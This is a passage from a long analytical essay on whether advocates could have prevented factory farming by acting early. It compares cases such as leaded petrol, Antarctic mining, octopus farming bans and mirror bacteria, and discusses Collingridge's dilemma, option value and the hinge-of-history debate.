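In 1930 an advocate would have had little evidence of how poultry farming would develop. Cages were a novelty, and most of the chicken that Americans ate came from surplus birds in egg flocks. The worst problem of the modern industry, the rapid growth of broilers, did not exist yet. Broilers now grow three times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and Singer cites an estimate by the veterinary scientist John Webster that about a third of them spend the last third of their lives in chronic pain because their legs cannot carry their weight. An advocate who foresaw the spread of indoor poultry farming would probably have campaigned against cages, which would not have helped broilers because they live loose on the floor of a shed.

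By 1950 the question was much easier to answer. American broiler production had doubled about every four years since 1934, and the government had published the numbers. An advocate who extended that trend would have predicted almost 4 billion broilers in 1960. That was more than twice the real figure, but the trend would have given her no reason to dismiss the industry as a fad.

Harrison's own work is further evidence that people could have known what was happening on British farms. She was neither a farmer nor a scientist, but with advice from experts she documented it in only about three years. She did have some advantages, and Kirchhelle disputes the legend that she came from nowhere, pointing to her vegetarian parents and Quaker beliefs. But the RSPCA had far more money and could have paid somebody to do the same work in 1955.

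If Bollard's dates are right, farmers built most of their close-confinement systems for pigs after *Animal Machines* had become a bestseller and warned the public, so ignorance can't explain the failure to stop these systems from spreading.

### Was a decision open?

Factory farming spread without a vote, as thousands of farmers bought cages and faster-growing chicks because those who didn't had higher costs than their neighbours. This resembles the slow, cumulative change that Capoccia and Kelemen exclude from their definition of a critical juncture. Governments had also just been through a war and wanted cheap, plentiful food. British rationing ended only in 1954, and a minister who proposed a rule in 1950 that raised egg prices would have struggled to win support.

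However, particular officials made some of the contributing decisions at a particular time. Officials in both countries could have refused to allow routine antibiotics in feed, or allowed them only on farms that gave animals a minimum amount of space. It is hard to say how much difference this would have made, since breeding and cheap feed would still have favoured large farms. Regulators were thinking about growth and disease, and I know of no animal group that asked them to consider crowding.

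The clearest open decision came in Britain between 1965 and 1971. The Brambell report had recommended regulations and the public was angry, but the ministry chose to issue advice instead of binding standards. The argument by analogy therefore fits the 1960s better than the 1920s, but by the 1960s the industry was already large.

### Did they have the power to change it?

Advocates in the United States had more influence than their record on farms suggests. *How factory farmers block progress* describes a 1957 Congressional hearing that screened undercover film of pigs at slaughter. The next year the Senate passed the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act by 72 votes to 9. President Eisenhower reportedly said that, judging by his mail, nobody was interested in anything else. The Humane Society of the United States, which campaigned heavily for the bill, was only four years old. But the law at first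 covered only meat sold to the federal government, and it left out chickens when Americans were raising more than a billion a year.

British advocates got a committee but not the law they wanted. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* reports that the government set up Brambell's committee after pressure from the RSPCA, but gave it a narrow, technical mandate to limit the risk of uncomfortable recommendations. The RSPCA did not refocus its campaigns to include farm animals until 1976, five years after the voluntary codes came out. This delay is probably the best evidence that advocates missed a chance.

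More recent campaigns give a better test of whether rules are easier to pass while an industry is small. Florida voters banned crates for pregnant sows in 2002, when the ban affected about 1,000 pigs, and Arizona voters did the same in 2006, when it affected none. In Ohio, which had about 30 million hens and a large pork industry, advocates had to accept a compromise that banned new battery cages but allowed existing ones. But industry size wasn't the only factor, since the Florida measure passed only narrowly, while California, with 20 million caged hens, passed a broader one in 2008 with 63 percent of the vote. Each side spent roughly $10 million on the California campaign.

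Larger industries may also oppose rules aimed at a small one. In 2012 the Humane Society and the main egg producers' association, whose members accounted for about 90 percent of American eggs, jointly asked Congress to require bigger cages. Pork and beef producers lobbied against the bill because they feared the precedent, and it failed. Poultry farmers were few and weak in 1930, but the more powerful cattlemen and meatpackers might have fought a rule about hens for the same reason.

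### Would the change have lasted?

The close-vote evidence suggests that a law that passes has a good chance of lasting for decades. Switzerland banned battery cages in 1978, and the ban is still in force. Britain and Sweden banned crates for calves and sows before the rest of the European Union, and Singer describes how the threat of cheap imports then led them to seek the same standards across the union. Trade pressure helped to spread their rules instead of undoing them. But they belonged to a union that could legislate for all its members, an option Britain did not have in the 1950s.

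The American transport law of 1873 was less successful. It is still in force but has done very little for most of its history. Congress weakened it in the early 1900s, and enforcement essentially stopped. Farmers then switched from trains to trucks, and the Department of Agriculture did not apply the law to trucks until 2007, by which time trucks carried about 95 percent of farm animals. A cage law passed in the 1930s could have become just as ineffective.

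Competition would have put constant pressure on any such law. Singer gives the example of Rembrandt, then the third-largest American egg producer, which allowed each hen 48 square inches. A hen needs about 87 square inches just to stand. Crowding killed some birds and made the rest lay fewer eggs, but the company still got more eggs from each expensive shed. If one state had required more space, farms in the next could have undersold its producers, unless the first state also banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in less space, as California later did.

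An early law would also have made less long-run difference than the argument assumes, because advocates have since won some of the same rules. According to Open Philanthropy's *Not inevitable, not impossible*, 47 percent of American hens and 62 percent of those in the European Union are now cage-free. If Britain had outlawed battery cages in 1968 and the law had held, the ban would have come 44 years earlier, which would have prevented a great deal of suffering but would not have made a permanent difference.

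Advocates missed an opportunity only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If each yes had a 50 percent chance, given a yes to the earlier questions, the chance of success would have been about 6 percent. The chance was surely much lower in 1930, but 6 percent may be about right for Britain in the late 1960s. With so many animals at stake, even that chance could have made working on farms a better choice than funding another dogs' home.

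### Horses and cars

The first animal protection societies set out to protect working horses. Those horses have mostly disappeared from city streets, more because engines replaced them than because of the societies' work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Some advocates hope that meat grown from cells or made from plants will replace farm animals in the same way.

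Others think that letting technology end factory farming would waste an opportunity. People gave up working horses because cars and tractors were better, without deciding that using horses was wrong, and they still race and ride them for fun. If technology ends factory farming, nobody will be able to end it for moral reasons, and later advocates for other mistreated groups will have no such victory to point to. Dello-Iacovo (2022), in *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories*, leans slightly towards this view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* likewise prioritizes lasting concern for animals over faster reforms, because people's values determine how they use technology.

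Some historical evidence supports this side. Dello-Iacovo cites the sociologist Richard York, who argues that fossil fuels and new machines made whales cheaper to catch, and that chemists found a new use for whale oil in margarine. Whaling declined only when there were few whales left, though many people think it declined because fossil fuels replaced whale oil. By contrast, the historian Seymour Drescher estimates that ending slavery cost Britain about 5 percent of its national income, which suggests that a moral movement can win against economic interests.

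Moral change can still come after the technology, and may even come more easily. Dello-Iacovo cites experiments in which eating meat led people to attribute less of a mind to animals, so people who no longer eat chickens may find it easier to take their interests seriously. However, a study by his own organisation, the Sentience Institute, found that learning about animal-free food made people less opposed to animal farming. We can't infer much from either finding about what a whole society would think decades after it stopped slaughtering animals.

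Advocates also gain little by holding out for a moral victory that would never have come. Without cars, for example, cities might still be full of working horses. A sensible compromise is to develop meat substitutes first and press for a ban once most people have switched, when the remaining farmers have less influence and fewer voters feel accused. The ban would also make it harder for the industry to return if meat from animals became cheaper again.

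### Antarctic mining and leaded petrol

Early action has sometimes had lasting results. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the countries that govern Antarctica by treaty adopted a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict conditions. Environmental groups wanted a complete ban. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify the convention, which could not take effect without them because both claim Antarctic territory. Two oil spills that year, one off the Antarctic coast, strengthened the case against mining. In 1991 the treaty countries signed a protocol banning mining, which took effect in 1998. From 2048, any of the main treaty countries can ask for a review, but they cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in place.

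The campaigners against Antarctic mining had advantages that opponents of caging hens lacked. Nobody was mining Antarctica, so there were no workers or customers to defend it, and two governments were enough to block the alternative. The ban has also not been tested much so far. Drilling through moving ice in such a remote place is expensive, and companies might have stayed away without a ban.

Leaded petrol shows how an early warning can fail. General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states stopped sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost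 universal use before the public noticed.

The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also recommended further study, since its own had lasted only months, but the government left most of this research to the industry, and sales resumed. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

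With leaded gasoline, people knew about the danger, the decision was still open, and the product was only two years old. Its opponents still lost, because the companies behind it included General Motors and Standard Oil, and because scientists had to prove a slow harm within a few months while motorists benefited immediately. Since a new product can have powerful backers, anyone looking for small industries to regulate should check who owns them.

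### Hindsight and selection

Knowing how events turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. A reader who knows about today's 9 billion animals will likewise see an advertisement for hen cages in a 1925 farming magazine as an obvious warning.

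The choice of example introduces a separate bias. People discuss the origins of factory farming because it became enormous, and rarely discuss small animal industries that stayed small. In 1913 South African farmers kept more than 750,000 ostriches for their feathers, which were one of the country's main exports, and there were ostrich farms in California and Arizona too. An advocate looking for a growing industry to regulate might easily have chosen ostrich farming, but the next year fashions changed and the market collapsed.

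Suppose that 100 new practices looked equally worrying in 1925 and that two of them later became enormous. An advocate who could work on only ten, and picked them at random, would have had about an 81 percent chance of missing both. The work might still have been worthwhile if success on either would have done enough good. But the history of factory farming alone doesn't show whether there were 10 similar candidates or 1,000. Antarctica and leaded petrol are also famous because of how they turned out, so those cases have the same limitation.

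A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known. Pearce mentions one such list, the 190 measures on food or drug purity that members of Congress introduced between 1879 and 1906, of which eight became law. A historian could draw a random sample from a list like this, or from every new farming method that a trade journal described in a given year. Assessors would then read only documents from before each decision and judge whether the outcome was open, how much was at stake and how long the effects would last. A second team would trace what happened, including to the measures that failed and the methods that nobody adopted.

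Comparing the two sets of results would show how often worrying small practices grew, and whether the assessors were better than chance at picking the ones that did. Obscure cases would be more useful, because it would be hard to keep the assessors from recognising famous ones. The sample would also have to be large. If one decision in 50 proved pivotal, a sample of 200 would contain only about four, too few to show reliably whether anyone could have spotted them.

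## Why attention to present harms can hide important decisions

Anyone who ranks problems by their current victims will give a low score to a small industry, and a score of zero to an industry, technology or institution that does not exist yet, however large it may become. By 1930 some American farmers were already raising broilers in sheds, but the industry was still small, so animal advocates who asked which animals were suffering most could reasonably have chosen to work on horses and dogs.

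Suppose a campaigner is choosing between two industries. One harms 20 million animals a year and will probably stay that size. The other has not started, but has a 10 percent chance of reaching 400 million animals a year in 20 years.

| | Existing industry | New industry |
|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed this year | 20 million | 0 |
| Animals harmed each year from year 20, if it grows | 20 million | 400 million |
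| Chance of reaching that size | 100% | 10% |
| Expected animals harmed over 50 years | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

The new industry is the larger problem in expectation, even if we ignore the animals it harms while it is growing. A campaigner who ranks problems by their current victims will still put it last, and would do so even if it might reach 4 billion animals a year, because her ranking doesn't include future victims.

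The mistake can be worse when the new industry is easier to stop than the existing one, as it may be because it has no workers or shareholders to defend it. Suppose a campaign has a 5 percent chance of preventing the new industry and a 1 percent chance of ending the existing one. The expected gain is 60 million animals for the new industry and 10 million for the existing one. The campaigner should target the new industry if its chance of growing is above about 1.7 percent. But the result depends on her guess about the campaign's chance of success, and hardly anyone can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

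Counting victims works well for comparing problems that stay roughly the same size, because the largest today will also be the largest later, but it fails for problems that grow or shrink quickly. In 1915, it would have led people to overrate the long-run importance of harm to working horses, because engines were about to replace most of them.

Attention to present harms can also miss decisions about institutions. In 1956 nobody was suffering from the lack of a clause letting national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice, but that clause, Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, turned out to matter a great deal.

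### A remarkable coincidence

Tobias Baumann, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, makes a more general argument. Most animal advocates choose their work for its effect on animals alive now or soon. Baumann thinks it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if this work were also the best for the long term. For example, passing a welfare reform in 2025 instead of 2030 matters a lot to animals alive in those five years, but much less to a longtermist, unless the reform also changes what happens later. He would put more effort into keeping the movement healthy, avoiding a permanent backlash, and extending concern to neglected groups such as invertebrates.

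Baumann qualifies this in a footnote, saying it is less surprising if the same broad aims, such as increasing people's consideration of neglected beings, are good for both the near and the distant future. A movement that is still inefficient may also be able to improve its short-term and long-term results together, for instance by becoming better organised.

The argument makes it unlikely that the same project is best in both the short and long term, but it can't be used to estimate how much long-term impact an advocate loses by choosing the best short-term project. If projects that help now also tend to help later, that project may achieve 90 percent of what the best long-term one would. If long-run effects vary by a factor of a thousand and have little to do with short-run effects, it may achieve almost nothing by comparison. Baumann says that long-term impact is much harder to quantify,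 and perhaps impossible, so he cannot say which case is closer to the truth.

Longtermists should apply the same suspicion to themselves, since it would also be a coincidence if the cause they already cared about turned out to be the best for the next thousand years. In a comment on the essay, Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute points out that the text would still make sense with "well-being measurement" in place of "animal advocacy". He suggests that democratic institutions, peace building and education might qualify too. Michael St Jules replies that people will probably press for better treatment of people eventually, whereas animals cannot press for anything, so he thinks work for animals has higher contingency in the scoring formula.

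### Why institutions favour the present

Political short-termism means preferring policies with quick net benefits to policies with larger benefits later. The usual explanations are that politicians want to win the next election, voters are impatient, lobbies resist immediate costs, and future people have no vote. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews 57 empirical studies and finds mixed evidence for these explanations.

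The evidence that upcoming elections make politicians neglect the long term is mixed. One study found that democracies pass significantly fewer climate laws in election years. Another found that members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental bills shortly before an election, even if they had taken large donations from oil and gas companies. A Canadian study found that local politicians were no more reluctant to invest in infrastructure when an election was near. There is better evidence that politicians with safe seats find it easier to impose costs now for benefits later.

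Voters may be less impatient than people think. In an American experiment on pension reform, doubts about whether the policy would work and whether the government could be trusted reduced support more than impatience did. Finnish voters in another experiment accepted policies that would bring benefits in 5 to 10 years, but support dropped significantly when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away.

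News coverage can encourage long-term spending, at least once something has broken. Ogami describes an experiment in which researchers told local American politicians about news coverage of infrastructure failures. Those who had faced an opponent at the last election became more willing to raise fees to pay for repairs. But people often blame the media as well for neglecting the long term, because journalists need an event to report and can't film a farm that nobody has built.

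Most of these studies test whether politicians will pay now to deal with a well-known problem, such as climate change or an underfunded pension. They do not test whether politicians overlook problems that have no victims yet, so they are only indirect evidence for the mechanism described above.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements about AI from African governments and the African Union, along with 13 national AI strategies. When these documents discussed risks, they focused on already visible ones, such as disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms, and rarely mentioned the concentration of power or the dangers of much more capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that near-term risks are more visible to politicians partly because deepfakes target them. They warn that their sample is small and shows what governments say in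 public, which may differ from what they do.

There is less evidence about the people who fund campaigns. Funders who ask for the number of beneficiaries per dollar probably tend to reject work on an industry with no current victims, because applicants have no number to give, but this is mostly an inference from how such measures work. The closest evidence is Freitas-Groff's report that funders of policy work typically credit a victory with about five years of effect. This practice would undervalue all lasting policies, including those that address present harms.

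### Octopus farms

Octopus farming is a useful case because legislators acted when there was almost nothing to regulate. In 2021 the Spanish company Nueva Pescanova announced plans for a farm in Gran Canaria. The farm would have produced 3,000 tonnes of octopus a year, or about a million animals, according to Plant Based News' *World's First Commercial Octopus Farm Plans Scrapped After Opposition* (2026).

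Washington State banned octopus farming on 13 March 2024, when there were almost no octopus farms anywhere. Gutzman, in *Washington State Enacts World's First Legislation to Ban Octopus Farming*, writes that there were none, but Wilkins, in *Efforts Grow to Ban Octopus Farming*, describes a small farm in Mexico, linked to a university laboratory, that slaughters and sells an average of 388 octopuses every four months.

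California passed its own ban that September. The law also prohibits businesses from knowingly selling farmed octopus, wherever the animal was raised (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bill to ban octopus farming in California*, 2024). The state senate approved the bill unanimously (SeafoodSource, *California becomes second US state to ban octopus farming*).

By May 2026, legislators had introduced similar bills in seven more states, the US Congress, Chile and Mexico, according to Food Ingredients First's *Coalition urges Japan to rethink octopus farming research support*. The bill in Congress was still in committee in March 2026, nine months after it was introduced. A Colombian bill would ban the farming of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, and would also ban imports from intensive farms abroad.

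In July 2026 Nueva Pescanova abandoned its plan. The American bans probably had little to do with this. Food Ingredients First's *Nueva Pescanova abandons world-first octopus farm after regulatory delays* reports that the company blamed slow administration and uncertainty about whether it would get permits. The Canary Islands government had asked for a fuller environmental assessment, partly because of evidence campaigners submitted, and this slowed the project considerably. Campaigners in Spain may therefore have made a difference, although much of the information about their role comes from them.

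Octopus farming may also be a bad business. At the Mexican farm, about 52 percent of the animals die before they can be sold, and about a third of those deaths are from cannibalism. If such farms would fail anyway, the bans prevent almost nothing. If somebody solves these problems, the bans will matter more, but mainly in the places that have them. Japan still funds research on octopus farming, and a Washington State law cannot stop a farm in Japan. California's ban on sales reaches further because it removes a market for foreign farms.

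The unanimous vote in California fits the argument that rules are easier to pass before an industry exists. But the vote is weak evidence that the rules are important, because legislators will also vote unanimously for a law that burdens nobody.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. If it escaped from a laboratory, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and crops.

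In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field until their analysis changed their minds. The group estimated that the technology was at least a decade away.

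The warning has since become official policy in some places. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by organisers of a September 2026 conference on the subject in Singapore, describes the main steps. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that cannot receive federal funding. But no binding global ban exists yet, and many of the restrictions apply only to public funding.

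Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026, so it is too early to say whether any of this has prevented one. The effect on research is easier to see. The European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019, but no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism now, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Probably the most important change so far is that some of the scientists best placed to build one have decided not to, though some of those projects may have ended for other reasons.

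Ireland also notes that scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992. Governments kept funding research on it for more than 25 years, so an early warning was not enough. The 2024 warning may have worked better because it came from people who would have done the research and who had studied the risks in detail.

Scientists also had little to lose by giving up the organism itself, which has few uses. But mirror-image molecules are useful, and chemists want to go on making drugs like etelcalcetide, which is given to dialysis patients and consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. There is no agreement about how far research toward a mirror cell may go before it should stop. A moratorium on these earlier steps would start to hold back useful work, and its supporters can expect more opposition.

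### The case for starting with present harms

People have several good reasons to concentrate on present harms, and some of these reasons apply even if only the long term matters.

People working on a present harm can learn from their mistakes. Suppose there are ten ways to reduce some harm and only one works. A campaigner who tries one each year and sees the results within that year will find the one that works in at most ten years, and can then put all her effort into it. If the harm is 30 years away, she may spread her effort across all ten for her entire career without discovering that nine are useless.

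Present victims also supply evidence and allies. Ruth Harrison could describe British factory farms because they existed, and readers of *Animal Machines* could go and see one. People who are being harmed can testify, organise, vote and correct the advocates who claim to speak for them. They give a campaign legitimacy that is hard to get when campaigning for people or animals who may never exist.

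Those being harmed now also have claims of their own. If a company is poisoning a town's water, the residents are owed clean water, even if the money needed to provide it would do more expected good in 2090. Many people think a government's duties to the people it is failing now shouldn't be treated as just another quantity in a cost-benefit calculation. Someone with this view may accept every number in the table above and still help the animals that are already in cages.

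Speculative harms can be made up to suit any agenda. A lobbyist who wants to ban a competitor's product can say that it has a 1 percent chance of harming a billion people, and nobody can show that the true figure is 0.001 percent. The scoring formula will then put the ban near the top of the list. Counting present victims has the great advantage that other people can check the count. Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI have a similar worry. As Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, these critics argue that such warnings draw attention away from harms that researchers have already demonstrated, and that this suits technology companies.

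Finally, dealing with a present harm may build an institution that prevents later ones. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 an official at the Food and Drug Administration used this law to hold up approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. By responding to the disaster in front of them, the legislators of 1938 protected people from a drug they had never heard of, and they probably did better than if they had tried to guess which drug would cause the next disaster.

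This last argument is hard to answer, but it supports only some work on present harms. Congress could have banned only the elixir. It did lasting good because it wrote a rule that covered every new drug, including those not yet invented. An advocate working on a present harm can look for the same opportunity by asking whether the remedy will also apply to the next product or industry of the same kind.

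The worry about invented harms calls for more caution, because anyone free to choose the 10 percent could use the table above to justify almost anything. A claim about a future harm deserves more weight if its proponents explain how the harm would happen, point to something people can already observe, and persuade experts who would lose out if the claim were accepted. The warning about mirror bacteria does well on these tests, and the one about octopus farming does reasonably well because a company had drawn up plans for a farm.

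### Whether the two compete for attention

If attention to future harms takes attention away from present ones, every early campaign hurts people who are suffering now. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention shifts this way for AI in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

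The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The main exception was the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This effect was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

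The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a person who hears about one danger stops caring about another. But reading five headlines and answering an opinion survey does not force anyone to give up one concern for another. A parliament, however, has a limited number of days for debate, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to one group cannot give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

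A different problem for campaigners may be that warnings about the distant future do not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of human extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation on AI, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience of the question but also a stake in it. If they are right, an advocate who cares mainly about the long term may still need to talk about present harms to get support.

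### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two sides cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it describes people supporting the same measure for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when nobody expects to resolve the underlying disagreement soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

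Stix and Maas write about AI policy. Someone worried about current disinformation and someone worried about society's ability to make good decisions in 50 years could both support rules against AI-generated propaganda. Limits on opaque systems that influence what people see and believe could protect citizens' independence now and also make it harder for one generation to lock in its values permanently. Stix and Maas also think that present problems affect how vulnerable a society will be to later ones. They argue that experts have more influence when they present a common position, as American scientists did in the campaign against missile defences before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

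The campaign against octopus farming seems to have united people with different concerns. Some object to the suffering of octopuses, some to the wild fish that farms would use as feed, and some to the risk of disease. They can all support a ban without agreeing on which of these matters most.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out where their reasons differ. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which stops the argument without committing anyone to anything. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing only on specific measures.

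Listing only policies that appeal both to people focused on present harms and to people focused on the long run can also hide pivotal decisions. Suppose one policy is worth 8 units to people alive now and 8 to later generations, while another is worth nothing now and 30 later. Both groups will support the first. The second will never get onto their shared list, although it does almost twice as much good in total. Its supporters will have to campaign for it separately, with fewer allies and no current victims to speak for it.

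## When to act and when to wait

A campaigner who has found a promising decision still has to choose when to work on it. She has the most influence early on, but that is also when she is most likely to push for the wrong rule.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known line, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Leaded petrol went through both stages between the 1925 conference and the phase-out that began about fifty years later.

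Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that few of the many people who cite the dilemma engage with them. Most of the remedies try to make mistakes easier to correct rather than easier to predict. He advised societies to keep several technologies going so that they never depend on one. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, even at some loss of efficiency, because a country that orders fifty small power stations can still cancel the last forty. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he favoured the option with the lowest fixed costs, because it wastes less money if it turns out badly.

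Collingridge also described how a forecast can make itself come true. Electricity planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to plentiful power, and the planners conclude from the extra demand that they were right. He called this the "hedging circle". Anyone who forecasts that a small industry will become large should check whether governments already subsidise it because they expect the same thing. If they do, the subsidy may be the decision to work on.

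*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. Governments can keep their rules flexible, or they can try to predict early what futures a technology might lead to. Collingridge relied mainly on flexibility, but a rule that is easy to correct is usually also easy to repeal, so it will tend to score low on persistence. The American drug law of 1938 offers one possible compromise, because its safety requirement has lasted while regulators can make a new decision about each drug.

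Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes what people know about a risk from their ability to control it. Governments have often managed new technologies well when the technologies caused harm in a familiar way. Chemists already understand what a new engine's exhaust does, for example, even if the engine is unlike any before it. Control has been slower and more bitter when scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

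Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of the dilemma, but the article counts it as a success because its accidents have killed far fewer people than its critics expected. Engineers cannot calculate the risk of a rare accident with any precision, but good control has made up for this, because there are few plants, competent organisations run most of them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. The article puts artificial intelligence among the hardest cases, where both knowledge and control are weak. The term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

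### The value of waiting

If you could learn more before making an irreversible choice, waiting has option value, which is the value of still being able to choose once you know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this value and showed that people who ignore it make irreversible choices too often. People ignore it when they use the usual method, which is to average the possible results of acting and go ahead if the average is positive.

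Suppose governments are considering a permanent ban on a new technology. Without a ban, the technology will do 10 units of harm in each of two periods. There is also a 50 percent chance that it will have valuable uses in the second period, in which case a ban would forgo 36 units of benefit. Everyone will know by the start of the second period whether these uses exist.

A permanent ban now prevents 20 units of harm at an expected cost of 18, so it is worth 2 units more than never banning the technology. If governments wait, they can choose to ban it in the second period only if it turns out to have no valuable uses. This has a 50 percent chance of preventing 10 units of harm, so it is worth 5. Waiting is therefore better, although it means accepting 10 units of harm in the meantime.

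This assumes that governments will still be able to pass the ban later. If the chance of that is only 30 percent, because by then an industry will have grown up to defend the technology, waiting is worth 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and the permanent ban is better. The ban is better whenever that chance is below 40 percent. Inaction is also close to irreversible in this case, so the wish to "keep our options open" does not settle whether to act or wait.

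A third choice is a temporary ban that governments can renew or drop once they know more:

| | Value if governments can certainly act later | Value if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, then decide | 5 | 1.5 |
| Temporary ban, then decide | 15 | 11.5 |

The temporary ban does best in both columns because it prevents the harm in the first period without giving up the valuable uses in the second. But if nobody could get it lifted, it would in effect be a permanent ban, worth only 2. The close-vote evidence makes that a serious possibility, since policies that pass tend to stay. An expiry date helps, but the ban may then lapse too soon, as the assault weapons ban did.

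The second column may be more realistic when harms spread quickly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems the case for intervening can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. An early measure might have prevented the harm, while a later, better-informed one may no longer work.

Waiting also has no option value unless somebody learns something while they wait. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Regulators who waited for better evidence on leaded petrol were mostly waiting for his research. Before recommending delay, an advocate should be able to say who will do the research, who will pay for it and when the results are due.

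### Is this an unusually influential time?

If most of the important decisions will come soon, a searcher should hurry. If they are spread over thousands of years, she may do better to save her money for people who will know more. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", because the next few centuries will be humanity's most dangerous and decisive.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we probably are not, at least in the sense that matters for deciding when to spend. He defines how influential a time is as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them. By this definition, influence requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but had no way of knowing it, was not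 influential. So a pivotal decision can come at a time that is not influential, if nobody can recognise it.

The definition matters because investing is attractive over long periods. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of that economy rises sevenfold over that time. MacAskill therefore thinks longtermists should invest unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

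#### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins with what you should believe about your own influence before looking at any evidence. If you know nothing special about yourself, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. The chance is far lower if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy.

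Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome such odds. To raise the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence must be about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments that AI or engineered diseases make this century special are informal, and as of 2020, few outside critics had examined them closely.

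MacAskill adds that the conclusion should make people suspicious of how they reached it. If someone deals out a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. People also notice the events around them more than those of other centuries. He quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

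#### The inductive argument

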